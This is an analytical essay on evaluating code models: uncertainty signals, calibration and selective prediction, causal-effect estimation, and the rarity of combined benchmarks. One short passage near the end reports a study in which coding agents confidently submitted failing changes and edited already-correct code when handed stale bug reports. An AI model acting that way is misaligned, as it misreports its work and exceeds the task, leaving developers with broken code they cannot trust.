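A developer with 100 new functions and time to review 20 needs to know which 20 are the riskiest, not each one's exact chance of being faulty. Any uncertainty signal can help if it tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. For example, a signal might give one function 3.1 and another 0.4. These numbers aren't probabilities, so their calibration can't be measured, but the developer can still use them to decide which function to review first.

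Evaluators often score an uncertainty signal with AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues measured the same ability in agents and called it "discrimination".

### Ambiguous tasks and missing knowledge

Suppose the developer asks for a function that sorts customers by name, but doesn't say whether to use first or last names. If the model writes each version half the time, its uncertainty comes from the request. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more training would not remove it. Suppose instead that she asks for code that uses a library released after the model's training ended. The library's documentation gives the right command, but the model has to guess between "load" and "read". This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from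 missing knowledge and shrinks with more information.

The standard way to separate the two is

H(y | x) = E[H(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ | x),

where x is the request, y the output and θ the model's parameters. H is entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the alternatives. It is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for an even choice between two. The first term on the right is the average entropy within each plausible version of the model (aleatoric), and the second, called mutual information, measures how much the versions disagree (epistemic). If two versions both split evenly between first and last names, the total is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If one version is certain of "load" and the other of "read", the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

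Researchers dispute whether anyone can make this split in a language model. According to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), no practical method can estimate the mutual information at that scale, so the paper uses a variance-based approximation. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the definitions themselves conflict. If a model has ruled out every command except "load" and "read", its epistemic uncertainty is at a maximum when defined as disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to zero when defined as their number. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds correlated at 0.8 to 0.999, though the example they show is an image classifier. A chatbot can also ask which name the developer meant, which removes the supposedly irreducible part of the uncertainty.

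Others still try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes a method that writes several clarified versions of a request and compares the answers. If the answers agree within each version but differ between versions, ambiguity is the likely cause. This can work only if the clarifications cover whatever the request left open. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, point out that the boundary between the two kinds depends on the information and models under consideration. An exact split therefore looks unlikely, but a rough one is useful because the remedies differ. A developer can clarify an ambiguous request, or give the model documentation for an unfamiliar library.

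### Entropy, disagreement and behaviour

The cheapest signals use the probabilities that a model assigns while it writes. The entropy of one token is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

summed over all possible next tokens. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.08 bits. An average over all tokens hides the few that matter, so *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) averages only the five highest entropies. For Qwen3-14B, this raised AUROC from 0.657 to 0.728. Entropy in the code was informative, while entropy in the comments was worse than guessing.

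Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, found that another form of entropy, calculated over whole sequences of tokens, had little relation to correctness for several models. For some, higher entropy was associated with correct answers. Because this form of entropy is calculated over tokens, it treats two wordings of the same program as different answers.

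Other signals measure disagreement. For a model that classifies code, evaluators can run the same input several times while randomly switching off parts of the network, or train several models separately, and record how much the predictions vary. For a model that writes code, they can sample several programs and group them by behaviour:

1. Sample, say, ten programs for the same request.
2. Run them all on the same inputs.
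3. Put programs with identical outputs in one group.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups' shares.

Suppose six of ten list functions are correct, three make the ordering mistake described at the start, and one leaves repeats in. The entropy is about 1.30 bits. If the inputs contained only numbers from 0 to 7, the three misordered functions would behave like the correct ones, and the entropy would drop to 0.47 bits.

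Entropy also treats a small difference in behaviour like a large one. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) instead measures how far the alternatives are from the program the user would see. It multiplies each group's share of the samples by the fraction of inputs on which that group differs from the user's program, then adds up the results. For example, if the user sees a correct list function, the three misordered functions differ from it on 20% of inputs, and the one with repeats differs on 90%, the score is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.15. *Code-MUE* (2026) also bases its signal on how sampled programs behave when run.

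All these methods fail when a model keeps making the same mistake. Wei and colleagues sampled six programs per problem on a set of easy programming problems, and looked at the problems where at least three programs were wrong. In 31% of these cases for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B, five or six programs had the same wrong behaviour. When they took three programs from each model instead, the figure fell to 6%, because the two models rarely made the same mistake.

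Mixing models also improved decisions about which answers to accept. With samples from Qwen3-Coder-30B alone, a cut-off that accepted 5% of the wrong answers accepted 18% of the correct ones. When half of the samples came from Qwen3-8B, the share of correct answers accepted rose to 49%. A developer would still have to review about half of the correct code.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

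Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers, rather than a score for one answer, and guarantees how often such sets contain the right one. Suppose a model sorts functions into four classes: no defect, wrong output, timeout and crash. An evaluator takes 99 functions with known classes, records for each 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct class, and finds the 90th smallest of these numbers. If that number is 0.8, the set for a new function includes every class with a probability of at least 0.2. A function with probabilities of 0.70, 0.22, 0.05 and 0.03 gets the set "no defect or wrong output", so a person should look at it.

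These sets contain the correct class at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is, though a poor model produces larger sets. But the guarantee holds only on average across functions. If 80% of functions get a single class and 20% get all four, the overall figure would be 90% even if the single classes were right only 87.5% of the time.

The guarantee assumes that the 99 functions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from one stable collection meet this condition, but functions from an old project followed by one from a new project generally don't. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that many older methods assume independent data from a single source, an assumption that generally fails for agents because each step depends on earlier ones. Generated code adds another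 difficulty because there is no short list of possible programs, and every program the model samples may be wrong.

### Selective prediction and the order of answers

In selective prediction, a system accepts the answers that a signal ranks as safest and passes the rest to a person. The share it accepts is its coverage. Suppose a signal ranks five answers from safest to riskiest, and the third and fifth are wrong. Accepting the first two gives 40% coverage with no errors, and accepting the first three gives 60% coverage with one error.

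| Answers accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy among them | 100% | 100% | 67% | 75% | 60% |

The accuracy-rejection curve plots these accuracies against the share of answers rejected. The area under it, or AUARC, is roughly their average, here 0.80. If both wrong answers were ranked last, it would be 0.87, and if the order were random, it would average 0.60, the model's overall accuracy. Because AUARC depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the quality of the signal, readers need to see both AUARC and accuracy.

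Suppose the five confidence scores were 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.93 and 0.90, far too high for a model with 60% accuracy. Platt scaling might turn them into 0.80, 0.70, 0.62, 0.50 and 0.38, which average 0.60. A developer who accepts the top three still gets the same three answers, including the wrong one. This holds for any strictly increasing function f, because

sᵢ > sⱼ if and only if f(sᵢ) > f(sⱼ).

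Rescaling doesn't change which answers are accepted at any given coverage, so AUARC stays the same. It does matter if the developer uses a fixed cut-off. If she accepts every answer scored above 0.9, she would accept four answers before the rescaling and none after it. Calibration can therefore help her choose the cut-off.

### Thirteen signals on two tasks

*Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, October 2026) tested how far this problem affects real code models. Rathnasuriya and Yang trained seven models for two classification tasks and computed 13 signals for each. One task was detecting vulnerable C functions from two open-source projects, and the other was sorting programming-contest solutions into the four classes used above.

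The measure mentioned earlier, whose ECE fell from 72.13% to 0.10%, was mutual information for CodeBERT on the second task. The rescaling method was isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the scores instead of a smooth curve. After rescaling, mutual information's AUARC was only 0.772 to 0.843 across the models, while the strongest signals reached 0.915 to 0.928. CodeBERT was right 84.4% of the time, so accepting its answers in random order would have done at least as well as ranking them by mutual information.

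A step function creates ties by giving many different scores the same value. The rescaled signal's Brier score was 0.132, the same as always predicting 84.4%. The excellent ECE therefore probably came from bucket collapse.

Other signals did rank answers usefully. On vulnerability detection, several reached an AUARC of about 0.754 with CodeBERT, compared with 0.633 for a random order and about 0.92 for a perfect one. But no signal was reliable for every model on both tasks. For DeepSeek-Coder, the probability of the predicted class differed from the actual accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in any bin on vulnerability detection, but by up to 29 points on defect prediction.

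The study is limited because its models are old and have at most 7 billion parameters. They were right only 60% to 64% of the time on vulnerability detection, where always guessing the more common class would be right about 54% of the time. None of them had to write code, so the results don't show which signals would work for a coding assistant. The argument about rescaling still applies to newer models because it is mathematical.

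### Signals for generated code

In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested 17 signals on generated code. These signals use token probabilities, similarity between sampled programs or a model's judgement. The table compares the best of them with two signals obtained by running the code.

| Study | Signal | Models | Benchmarks | AUROC |
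|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathnasuriya and Yang | Best of 17 in each case | Four with 7–8 billion parameters | HumanEval+, MBPP+ | 0.60–0.70 |
| *Code Is More Than Text* | Token entropy, agreement between plans and tests the model wrote itself, combined | Five with 14–32 billion parameters | APPS, HumanEval, MBPP | 0.78 on average |
| He and colleagues | Distance in behaviour | Claude Opus 4.5, one Gemini model and two GPT models, including GPT-4o mini | LiveCodeBench | 0.81–0.84 |
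| He and colleagues | Distance in behaviour | GPT-4o mini | BigCodeBench | 0.67 |

Running the code appears to help, but the table doesn't prove it because the models and tasks differ between rows. The result in the first row is also too favourable, because the researchers picked the best signal after seeing the results. For the third row, He and colleagues made their inputs by altering the benchmark's own test cases, which a developer with a new request wouldn't have. Without them, AUROC for GPT-4o mini fell from 0.844 to 0.787. The score on BigCodeBench is low because its tasks often allow several valid outputs, so two correct programs can return different ones.

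For Claude Opus 4.5, AUROC was 0.825, and about 17% of its programs were faulty. If the scores of correct and faulty programs followed bell curves of equal width, reviewing the riskiest fifth of programs would catch about 57% of the faulty ones, compared with 20% for a random fifth. About 9% of the unreviewed programs would be faulty. That may be tolerable for the one-off script described earlier, but not for the payment system, where skipping review made sense only at a fault rate below 0.017%.

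Selecting answers with a poor confidence signal can give worse results than using no signal. On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama passed 6.5% of tasks and Qwen2.5-Coder passed 8.2%. Rathnasuriya and Yang kept the 10% of each model's programs with the highest average confidence, and none of them passed. Each group had about 114 programs, and the chance that a random group of that size would contain no passing programs is below one in a thousand. On MBPP+, the same rule raised CodeLlama's accuracy from 46% to 66% but left OpenCoder's at 71%.

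### What to do with a doubtful answer

*When to Answer and When to Defer* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) proposes that a system withholding an uncertain answer first try to fix the cause of the uncertainty. If the request lacks information, the system drafts a plan or compares several interpretations. If the model lacks knowledge, the system supplies documentation or runs a compiler. If the task is too hard, the system breaks it into smaller ones. It gives up if the uncertainty remains high. This approach uses the distinction between ambiguity and missing knowledge without requiring an exact measure of either.

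The proposal is at an early stage. A form of Platt scaling that gives extra weight to wrong answers cut DeepSeek-Coder's expected calibration error (ECE) on MBPP+ from 0.223 to 0.072. Accuracy was above 70% when the system accepted 80% of answers, but that figure doesn't show how much deferring helped without the accuracy on all answers for comparison.

For coding agents, *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests using uncertainty to decide whether to read more files, commit to a fix, ask the user or undo the last step. The signals may not be reliable enough for this yet. In experiments by Lin, Lan and colleagues, agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence in later steps.

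### What a buyer would need to see

In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang recommend that evaluators report the error rate among accepted answers. For a security tool, they would also count the vulnerable functions that the tool accepts as safe. Evaluators should use one set of examples to find the cut-off that accepts the most answers while keeping errors below a stated target, then test that cut-off unchanged on another set.

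A useful report might state that, on 5,000 functions from payment projects, a signal based on five sampled programs accepted 3,000 (60%), of which 12 (0.4%) were faulty, compared with 9% of all 5,000. The buyer could then see the benefit, the remaining risk and the number of extra samples needed. The report should also give AUROC and the number of answers tied at the cut-off. If the vendor presents the signal as a probability, the report should include ECE and the skill score.

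To meet the payment system's limit of 0.017% with 95% confidence, the vendor would need about 18,000 accepted functions without a single fault.

The vendor would also have to repeat the test after every model update. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared two models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Average confidence in OpenCoder's failing programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92, with no clear change in how well confidence separated good programs from bad. For DeepSeek-Coder, AUROC rose from 0.44, slightly worse than chance, to 0.57, slightly better than chance.

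## Causality: whether a test can show why a model succeeds or fails

An uncertainty signal can show the developer that her list function is probably faulty, but not whether rewording her request would help. To find that out, she needs to know what caused the fault. Papers on code models use "causality" in three senses, which require different tests.

### Effects, mechanisms and causal reasoning

Causality can mean how something people can change, such as the wording of a request or the training data, affects a model's performance. It can also mean the mechanism inside the model that produces an answer, or the model's reasoning about cause and effect in programs.

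Causal reasoning about programs is the easiest to score, because an evaluator can change a program and run it. For example, the correct list function keeps a number from the first list if it is "in b", the second list. The evaluator asks the model what the function would return for [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] if that condition read "not in b", then runs the altered function and gets [5, 8]. The score is the share of such questions that the model answers correctly. *CounterBench* (2025) evaluates this kind of "what if", or counterfactual, reasoning. A good score doesn't explain the model's own mistakes, since a model that reasons well about other people's code can still write a faulty function.

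The mechanism behind a model's success or failure is harder to score. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could predict whether Qwen3-4B's code would be correct, using the model's internal activations from before it wrote any. The classifier's AUROC was 0.842 after the researchers removed the linear influence of prompt length, compared with 0.657 for length alone. So the activations contain information about correctness that length doesn't explain, but the model may not use it when writing the code.

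Researchers can test whether information about correctness in a model's activations affects the code it writes by altering those activations. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studied six diffusion models, which write code by repeatedly revising a partly hidden sequence. Classifiers could tell passing attempts from failing ones, but pushing the activations towards "correct" didn't reliably improve the code, while pushing them the other way made it worse. The result also depends on how researchers extract the information. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) found no single best way to extract a "correctness" direction from a model's activations.

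*Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with programming languages. The researchers used twelve internal components to steer CodeLlama-7B towards writing Rust, and leaving out any one of them made no difference to the score. When they steered Qwen2.5-Coder-14B towards C# at a strength of 2, all the intended requests produced C# and none of the control requests did. At a strength of 4, the intended requests all still produced C#, but the control outputs also contained enough C# to be counted as C#. A standard that scored only the intended effect would rate both settings as perfect.

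Most causal evaluations of code models measure how much an outside factor changes performance. The size of that change is a natural score, but a simple comparison can give a badly wrong estimate of it.

### How a common cause creates a false gap

Suppose evaluators test a model on 1,000 buggy functions and 1,000 fixed ones. Its accuracy is 80% on short functions and 50% on long ones, and this is the same for buggy and fixed functions.

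| | Short functions | Long functions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 200, of which 160 right | 800, of which 400 right | 56% |
| Fixed code | 800, of which 640 right | 200, of which 100 right | 74% |

Bugs do not lower the model's score. In the last column, the model scores 18 percentage points lower on buggy code because long code is more likely to contain bugs and the model does worse on long code. Length is therefore a confounder, a common cause of the factor (bugs) and the outcome (the model's score).

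The quantity evaluators want is the average treatment effect,

ATE = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)].

Here Y is the outcome, T is 1 for buggy code and 0 for fixed code, and E stands for the average. The "do" means that someone sets T, as in an experiment, instead of observing whatever value it happens to have. Without an experiment, evaluators can estimate each term by adjustment:

E[Y | do(T = t)] = Σ E[Y | T = t, Z = z] × P(Z = z),

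where the sum covers every value z of the confounder Z. They calculate accuracy separately for short and long code, then weight the two figures by how common each length is in the whole collection. Half of the 2,000 functions are long, so buggy code scores 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%. Fixed code also scores 65%, and the effect is zero.

This works only if Z includes every common cause. If nobody had recorded length, or anything closely related to it, no calculation could remove the false gap.

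Adjusting for length also works only if length is a common cause of bugs and accuracy. A causal graph shows this assumption as arrows from length to bugs and from length to accuracy. Suppose instead that bugs make the code longer, because programmers add workarounds. The arrows would then run from bugs to length and from length to accuracy, and the 18-point gap would be a real effect, since fixing the bugs would shorten the code and raise accuracy. Adjusting for length would wrongly remove that effect. The table is identical in both cases, so the data can't show which graph is right.

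An effect that passes through something else, as this one passes through length, is indirect, and any other effect is direct. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022) used this distinction in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* to improve models that read code. Variable names can mislead a model directly, but they also help it when it considers them together with the rest of the code. The researchers estimated the direct effect and subtracted it. In function naming, this improved CodeBERT's score by 37.9% when the variables had random new names, and by 0.5% on the original code.

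### The four steps of do_code

In *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (2023), Palacio, Velasco and colleagues turned this reasoning into do_code, a procedure for code models that they revised in 2024.

1. Draw the causal graph. Experts name the factor, the outcome and the likely confounders, such as lines of code or the number of loops, and draw the arrows between them.
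2. Identify the effect. The researchers check whether the graph lets them calculate the effect from the data they have. A rule called the back-door criterion shows which confounders to adjust for. They can also use an instrumental variable, which influences the factor but affects the outcome only through it.
3. Estimate the effect. For a yes-or-no factor such as a bug, they calculate each function's propensity score, the chance that a function like it is buggy, and compare buggy and fixed functions with similar scores. In the example above, the score is 0.8 for long functions and 0.2 for short ones. For a factor with many values, such as the number of layers in a model, they fit a straight line.
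4. Try to refute the estimate. Adding a random variable as an extra confounder, or dropping a random part of the data, should leave the estimate unchanged. Replacing the factor with a random one, a placebo, should bring the estimate close to zero. Simulating a hidden common cause shouldn't change it drastically.

### Bugs, near-duplicates and layers

Palacio and colleagues mainly studied small models that they trained on Java code. Two were recurrent networks, an older design that reads code one token at a time, and another was a six-layer version of GPT-2, a design from 2019. All are far behind today's code models. The outcome in the table is cross-entropy, which is higher when the model gives the actual code a lower probability; the researchers ran no programs. The figures are for the plain recurrent network, the improved one (GRU) and GPT-2, in that order.

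| Factor | Association with cross-entropy | Estimated causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy or fixed code | Distances of 0.73, 0.23 and 0.67 | −0.0003, −0.00002 and −0.0002 |
| Edits between near-duplicates | Correlations of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.45 | 0.63, 0.87 and 0.56 |
| Number of layers | Correlations of −0.09 and −0.49 (GRU and GPT-2 only) | −0.006 and −0.012 |

The researchers conclude that bugs don't affect the models' predictions and that confounders created the apparent link. The effects are indeed tiny, but the explanation is doubtful. They suggest code length as the confounder because it correlates closely with cross-entropy. But length can create a false link only if it differs between buggy and fixed code, and they found almost no difference. The distance between the two length distributions was 0.06, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

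The distances in the table's first row use the same scale, which measures how easy it is to tell two sets of numbers apart, not how far apart they are. If all the scores in one set lie between 5.0000 and 5.0001 and all those in the other lie between 5.0002 and 5.0003, the distance is 1 even though the averages differ by only about 0.0002. A large distance and a tiny effect can therefore both be correct without any confounding.

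The near-duplicates are pairs of methods that differ only in details such as names, values, layout and comments. The researchers measured how many edits separate the two methods in each pair and how much the models' cross-entropy differs between them. They say the result shows that duplicates in the training data affect performance. But the pairs were test inputs, and the training code came from a different collection, so the study doesn't show the effect of removing duplicates from the training data.

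The size of this effect is also uncertain. Using an instrumental variable instead of the back-door adjustment reduced the estimates to between 0.0008 and 0.0018, hundreds of times smaller. Simulating a hidden common cause cut the original estimates roughly in half, and there was too little data to run two of the four refutation tests. Palacio and colleagues nevertheless call the result stable. They were stricter about the effect of removing comments from code, and declined to interpret it because the refutation tests changed the estimates. For example, adding a random variable reduced the estimate for the plain recurrent network from 0.0023 to 0.0011.

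The researchers also compared the number of layers in GPT-2 with the probability it gave to the correct token when that token was part of a block's structure, such as a bracket. The correlation was 0.725, but the estimated effect was only 0.018, which they take as a sign of confounding. But the two numbers have different units. If 0.018 is the gain from one extra layer, as it normally would be in a straight-line fit, going from 6 layers to 24 would raise the probability by about 32 percentage points, which is a large effect. The researchers also chose the number of layers, so the length of the test code can't have influenced it.

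### Later studies of code models

More recent studies change the factor directly and test the model on the same tasks before and after. Gupta, Bhatt and Jana (2025), in *CodeSCM*, removed one part of the prompt at a time and measured the loss in pass@1. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's results on two sets of short Python exercises.

| Part removed from the prompt | Loss on HumanEval+ (points) | Loss on mMBPP+ (points) |
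|---|---|---|
| Description in ordinary language | 42.1 | 19.1 |
| Meaningful function name | 18.9 | 42.9 |
| Examples of inputs and outputs | 5.5 | 12.3 |
| Code such as the function's opening line | 1.8 | 1.3 |

The description mattered most on one set of tasks and the function's name on the other, so even a well-measured effect may not hold for other tasks. Without any description, GPT-4 Turbo still solved about 40% of HumanEval+. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model either inferred the task from the function's name or had memorised the benchmark. The smallest effects in the table are uncertain, since 1.8 points on HumanEval+ is three tasks out of 164.

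Gupta and colleagues say they don't account for confounders. This matters less than it may seem because they changed the prompts themselves and tested each prompt on the same tasks, so a task's difficulty can't have influenced which prompt it got.

*A Causal Perspective on Measuring, Explaining and Mitigating Smells in LLM-Generated Code* (Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) applies the do_code approach to "code smells", patterns that make code harder to read or maintain. The paper uses 500 examples of each of 41 smells and measures how much probability a model gives to the tokens in each one. It concludes that the prompt and the model's architecture matter most, and that a better prompt reduces the tendency to produce smells.

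The finding about prompts rests on a fair comparison, because the researchers changed only the prompt and kept the model and the code the same. For architecture, they compared CodeLlama, Mistral, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2, but these models also had different training data, so the result shows the effect of switching models, not of architecture alone. The researchers also tested different ways of choosing each token, and adjusted for the length of the code. But they note that some of these methods produce longer code, so adjusting for length may remove part of the effect they wanted to measure.

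Rodriguez-Cardenas, Garryyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models*, extended do_code to other questions in software research. As a demonstration, they gave GPT-3 about 2,900 incomplete functions with three prompts and measured how much its code differed from the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares two of the prompts with the third, which contained only part of the code and a short instruction. Negative numbers mean the code was closer to the original than with the third prompt.

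| Prompt | Raw difference | Adjusted for features of the code | With instrumental variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the function's opening line | +0.009 | +0.004 to +0.009 | +0.14 |
| Opening line, partial code and description | −0.008 | −0.010 to −0.008 | +0.14 |

The table doesn't support the paper's claim that the fuller prompt only appeared to help because of confounders such as the code's length and complexity. Two of the three adjustment methods gave the same effects as the raw comparison, with p-values of 0.001. The third found an effect of similar size for the fuller prompt, but it wasn't statistically significant. Every function got every prompt, so these features of the code could not confound the comparison. The improvement was small, but there is no sign that it was false.

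The last column comes from two other causal graphs, which treat features of the prompt, such as its length, as instrumental variables. An instrument has to influence which prompt a function gets, but here the choice of prompt determines the length. With this mistake in the graph, a prompt that helped slightly appeared to do considerable harm.

### Should a standard rely on causal graphs?

Since the wrong graph can reverse a result, a standard would need some way to choose the right one. Software can propose graphs from data, but *Shaky Structures* (Hulse, Eisty and Menzies, 2025) found that such graphs are unstable. The study tested four graph-generating programs on 23 datasets about software projects. When two programs analysed the same data, the median overlap was 0.25, so only a quarter of the arrows found in either graph appeared in both. The graph for one release of a program called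 Ant showed longer code causing bugs, while the graph for an earlier release showed bugs leading to longer code. The researchers acknowledge that the 0.25 may overstate the problem, but removing even a random tenth of the data often changed a substantial share of the arrows.

In do_code, experts draw the graph, which avoids the instability of automatic methods but makes the result depend on the experts. Palacio and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the explanation relies heavily on the graph. Hulse and colleagues don't regard hand-drawn graphs as reliable either. For example, two vendors' experts could reasonably disagree about whether length causes bugs.

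The best reply is controlled intervention. If evaluators change the factor themselves and keep the tasks the same, they can measure its effect by the difference in scores and don't need a causal graph to adjust for confounding. Perturbation tests already do this for paraphrases and renamed variables. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) also calls for controlled experiments, because its finding that vaguer prompts sometimes help could be due to coincidence or confounding.

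Controlled interventions cost much more when the factor being tested is part of training. To measure the effect of duplicates in the training data, a company would have to train otherwise identical models with and without them. It could do this with small models, but the effect might differ in a large one. An outside evaluator usually can't run this experiment on a finished model.

Refutation tests, which defenders also cite, are weaker evidence. Suppose nobody had recorded length in the example of buggy and fixed code, so an evaluator reported a false effect of −18 points. The estimate would pass three of these tests, because adding a random variable or dropping a tenth of the data would leave it at −18, and replacing the treatment with a placebo would give about zero. Simulating a hidden common cause could reveal the problem, but the result would depend on how strong a cause the evaluator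 chose to simulate.

In the GPT-3 study, for example, one of the two estimates of +0.14 failed its refutation tests. The other passed both tests, although the direct comparison put that effect at +0.009. An estimate that passes these tests is stable under certain changes to the analysis, but it can still be wrong.

A standard would also have to specify a scale for reporting an intervention's effect. If an intervention lowers one model's score from 0.9 to 0 and another's from 0.7 to 0, the effects are 0.9 and 0.7, even though both scores fell as far as they could. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) therefore divides each effect by the largest one possible, which gives 100% for both. As with robustness, readers would also need the original scores.

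### A benchmark with known effects

Researchers could find out how far to trust these methods by testing them on data where the true effect is known. They could take several thousand working functions, half of them short and half long, insert a bug into a copy of each, and run a model on both versions. Suppose the model gets 80% of the short functions and 50% of the long ones right without the bug, and 75% and 45% with it. The bug's true effect is then −5 percentage points for both lengths.

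They would then hide part of the data to create confounding. For each long function, they would keep the buggy version with 80% probability and otherwise keep the working version. For each short function, they would do the reverse. In the remaining data, buggy code would score about 51% and working code 74%, a gap of 23 points. Independent teams would receive only this data, draw their own graphs and estimate the effect.

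The benchmark would need several versions. In one, the bug would have no effect, to show how often a method finds an effect that doesn't exist. Another would leave out length, and a good method should report that it can't identify the effect. In a third, the change would make the code longer, so a team adjusting for length would get the wrong answer. For training factors, researchers could train many small models and randomly choose which ones get duplicated data.

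Organisers would score how close each estimate came to the true effect and how often the teams' 95% intervals contained it. They would also check whether refutation tests rejected wrong estimates more often than right ones. If most teams came close to −5, a standard could accept estimates from causal graphs when experiments are impractical. If the estimates ranged from −23 to 0 depending on who drew the graph, the standard should accept causal claims only from controlled experiments.

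## Why code models have few combined evaluations

Researchers have imperfect ways to measure a code model's robustness, calibration and other properties, but they rarely measure several of these on the same current models. A buyer can therefore learn that one model still performs well when variables are renamed and that another's stated confidence is accurate, but still be unable to compare the two models.

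*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving model-written code, for example by making it more secure or easier to maintain. Only 70 (11%) measured any quality beyond the one they set out to improve. Nearly three in ten of the results that reported an improvement gave no figure for correctness, so a technique that made code more secure by stopping it from working correctly could have looked like a success. The review covers ways of improving code, not evaluations of models, so 11% is only a rough guide to how rare combined evaluations are.

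Kadam also ran 66 of these techniques on one model and compared them with a simple baseline, in which the model writes several programs and an automatic ranker picks one. Fifty-one techniques improved their target over a single attempt, but only one clearly beat the baseline, about as many as chance would produce. Gains that look convincing in separate studies can disappear when techniques are tested on the same model against the same baseline.

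### What current evaluations cover

Gao and colleagues describe TREAT as the first holistic evaluation of code models. They compare it with seven earlier benchmarks, none of which tests robustness. TREAT covers 26 models and more than ten tasks, including translating code, reviewing it and building web pages, but far fewer properties. It tests robustness only on output prediction, so it doesn't show whether a reworded request leads to worse code. It doesn't measure calibration, uncertainty or causal effects. It tests whether models can find vulnerabilities in existing code but not whether the code they write is secure, a gap that Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

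TREAT gave each task's instructions in three wordings to make the scores fairer, and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked anywhere from 3rd to 18th depending on the wording. The same runs could supply robustness scores that TREAT doesn't report, for tasks other than output prediction. These would have to measure changes in score instead of rank, because all 26 models were within 5 percentage points of one another on code review, so a tiny change there can move a model many places.

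Evaluations of coding agents increasingly report consistency. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), agents attempted each task three times, and the share of tasks they solved at least once was two to three times the share they solved every time. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which used five attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and every time on 9. GPT-6 Astra earned it at least once on 36 and every time on 15. The paper recommends Claude to users who can check several attempts, and GPT-6 Astra to those who need a single attempt to be right. The second recommendation is doubtful, because 26.6% of Claude's runs earned full credit, compared with 23.4% of GPT-6 Astra's.

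*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) comes close to a combined evaluation of coding agents. Four models attempted 50 real bug fixes five times each. On 19 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a change every time and every change failed. Those runs would get a perfect score if judged on consistency alone. Mehta also gave the models reports of bugs that were already fixed, and they edited the correct code anyway in 60% to 90% of runs. Mehta calls the failed changes "confident" because the agents submitted them, not because the agents stated a probability.

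Other recent work pairs correctness with a different property. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes functional and security tests of the same code. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) scores agents' confidence on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-NFI* (2026) measures whether agents can improve working code without breaking it and repeats each test five times.

| Properties measured on the same models | Evaluations |
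|---|---|
| Correctness, with no robustness test | HumanEval, MBPP, LiveCodeBench, BigCodeBench, FullStackBench, CoCo-Bench, AutoCodeBench |
| Correctness and robustness (output prediction only) | TREAT |
| Correctness and consistency | *SWE Atlas*, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* |
| Correctness, consistency and leaving correct code alone | Mehta |
| Correctness, consistency and improvements to working code | *SWE-NFI* |
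| Correctness and confidence | *Confidence Comes from Experience* |
| Correctness and security | *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* |
| Correctness, security and calibration | Siddiq and colleagues |
| Correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security | Kadam |

No row combines robustness with calibration, and none includes a causal test.

*Towards Trustworthy LLMs for Code* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more ambitious framework, DataTrust, that would link each weakness in a model to a weakness in its training data. For example, if a model wrote code with a known vulnerability, DataTrust would search the training data for similar code. It would cover robustness, security, privacy, copyright, fairness and whether code is up to date, but not calibration. It would also publish leaderboards for both models and training data.

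The paper presents DataTrust as a vision and gives no results. It lists a prototype only as future work, limited to a few properties such as security and copyright, and it is unclear whether anyone has built it. The practical problems are considerable. One open model's training data contains 603 million files, and even experienced developers may struggle to confirm a vulnerability that a leaderboard relies on.

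### What the extra runs cost

A pass rate needs only one run per task and produces a number that anyone can rank. Other properties need more runs. On a benchmark with 500 tasks, five repeats of each original request take 2,500 runs. If evaluators add five paraphrases of each request and repeat those five times too, they need

500 × 6 × 5 = 15,000 runs,

which is 30 times as many as for a simple pass rate.

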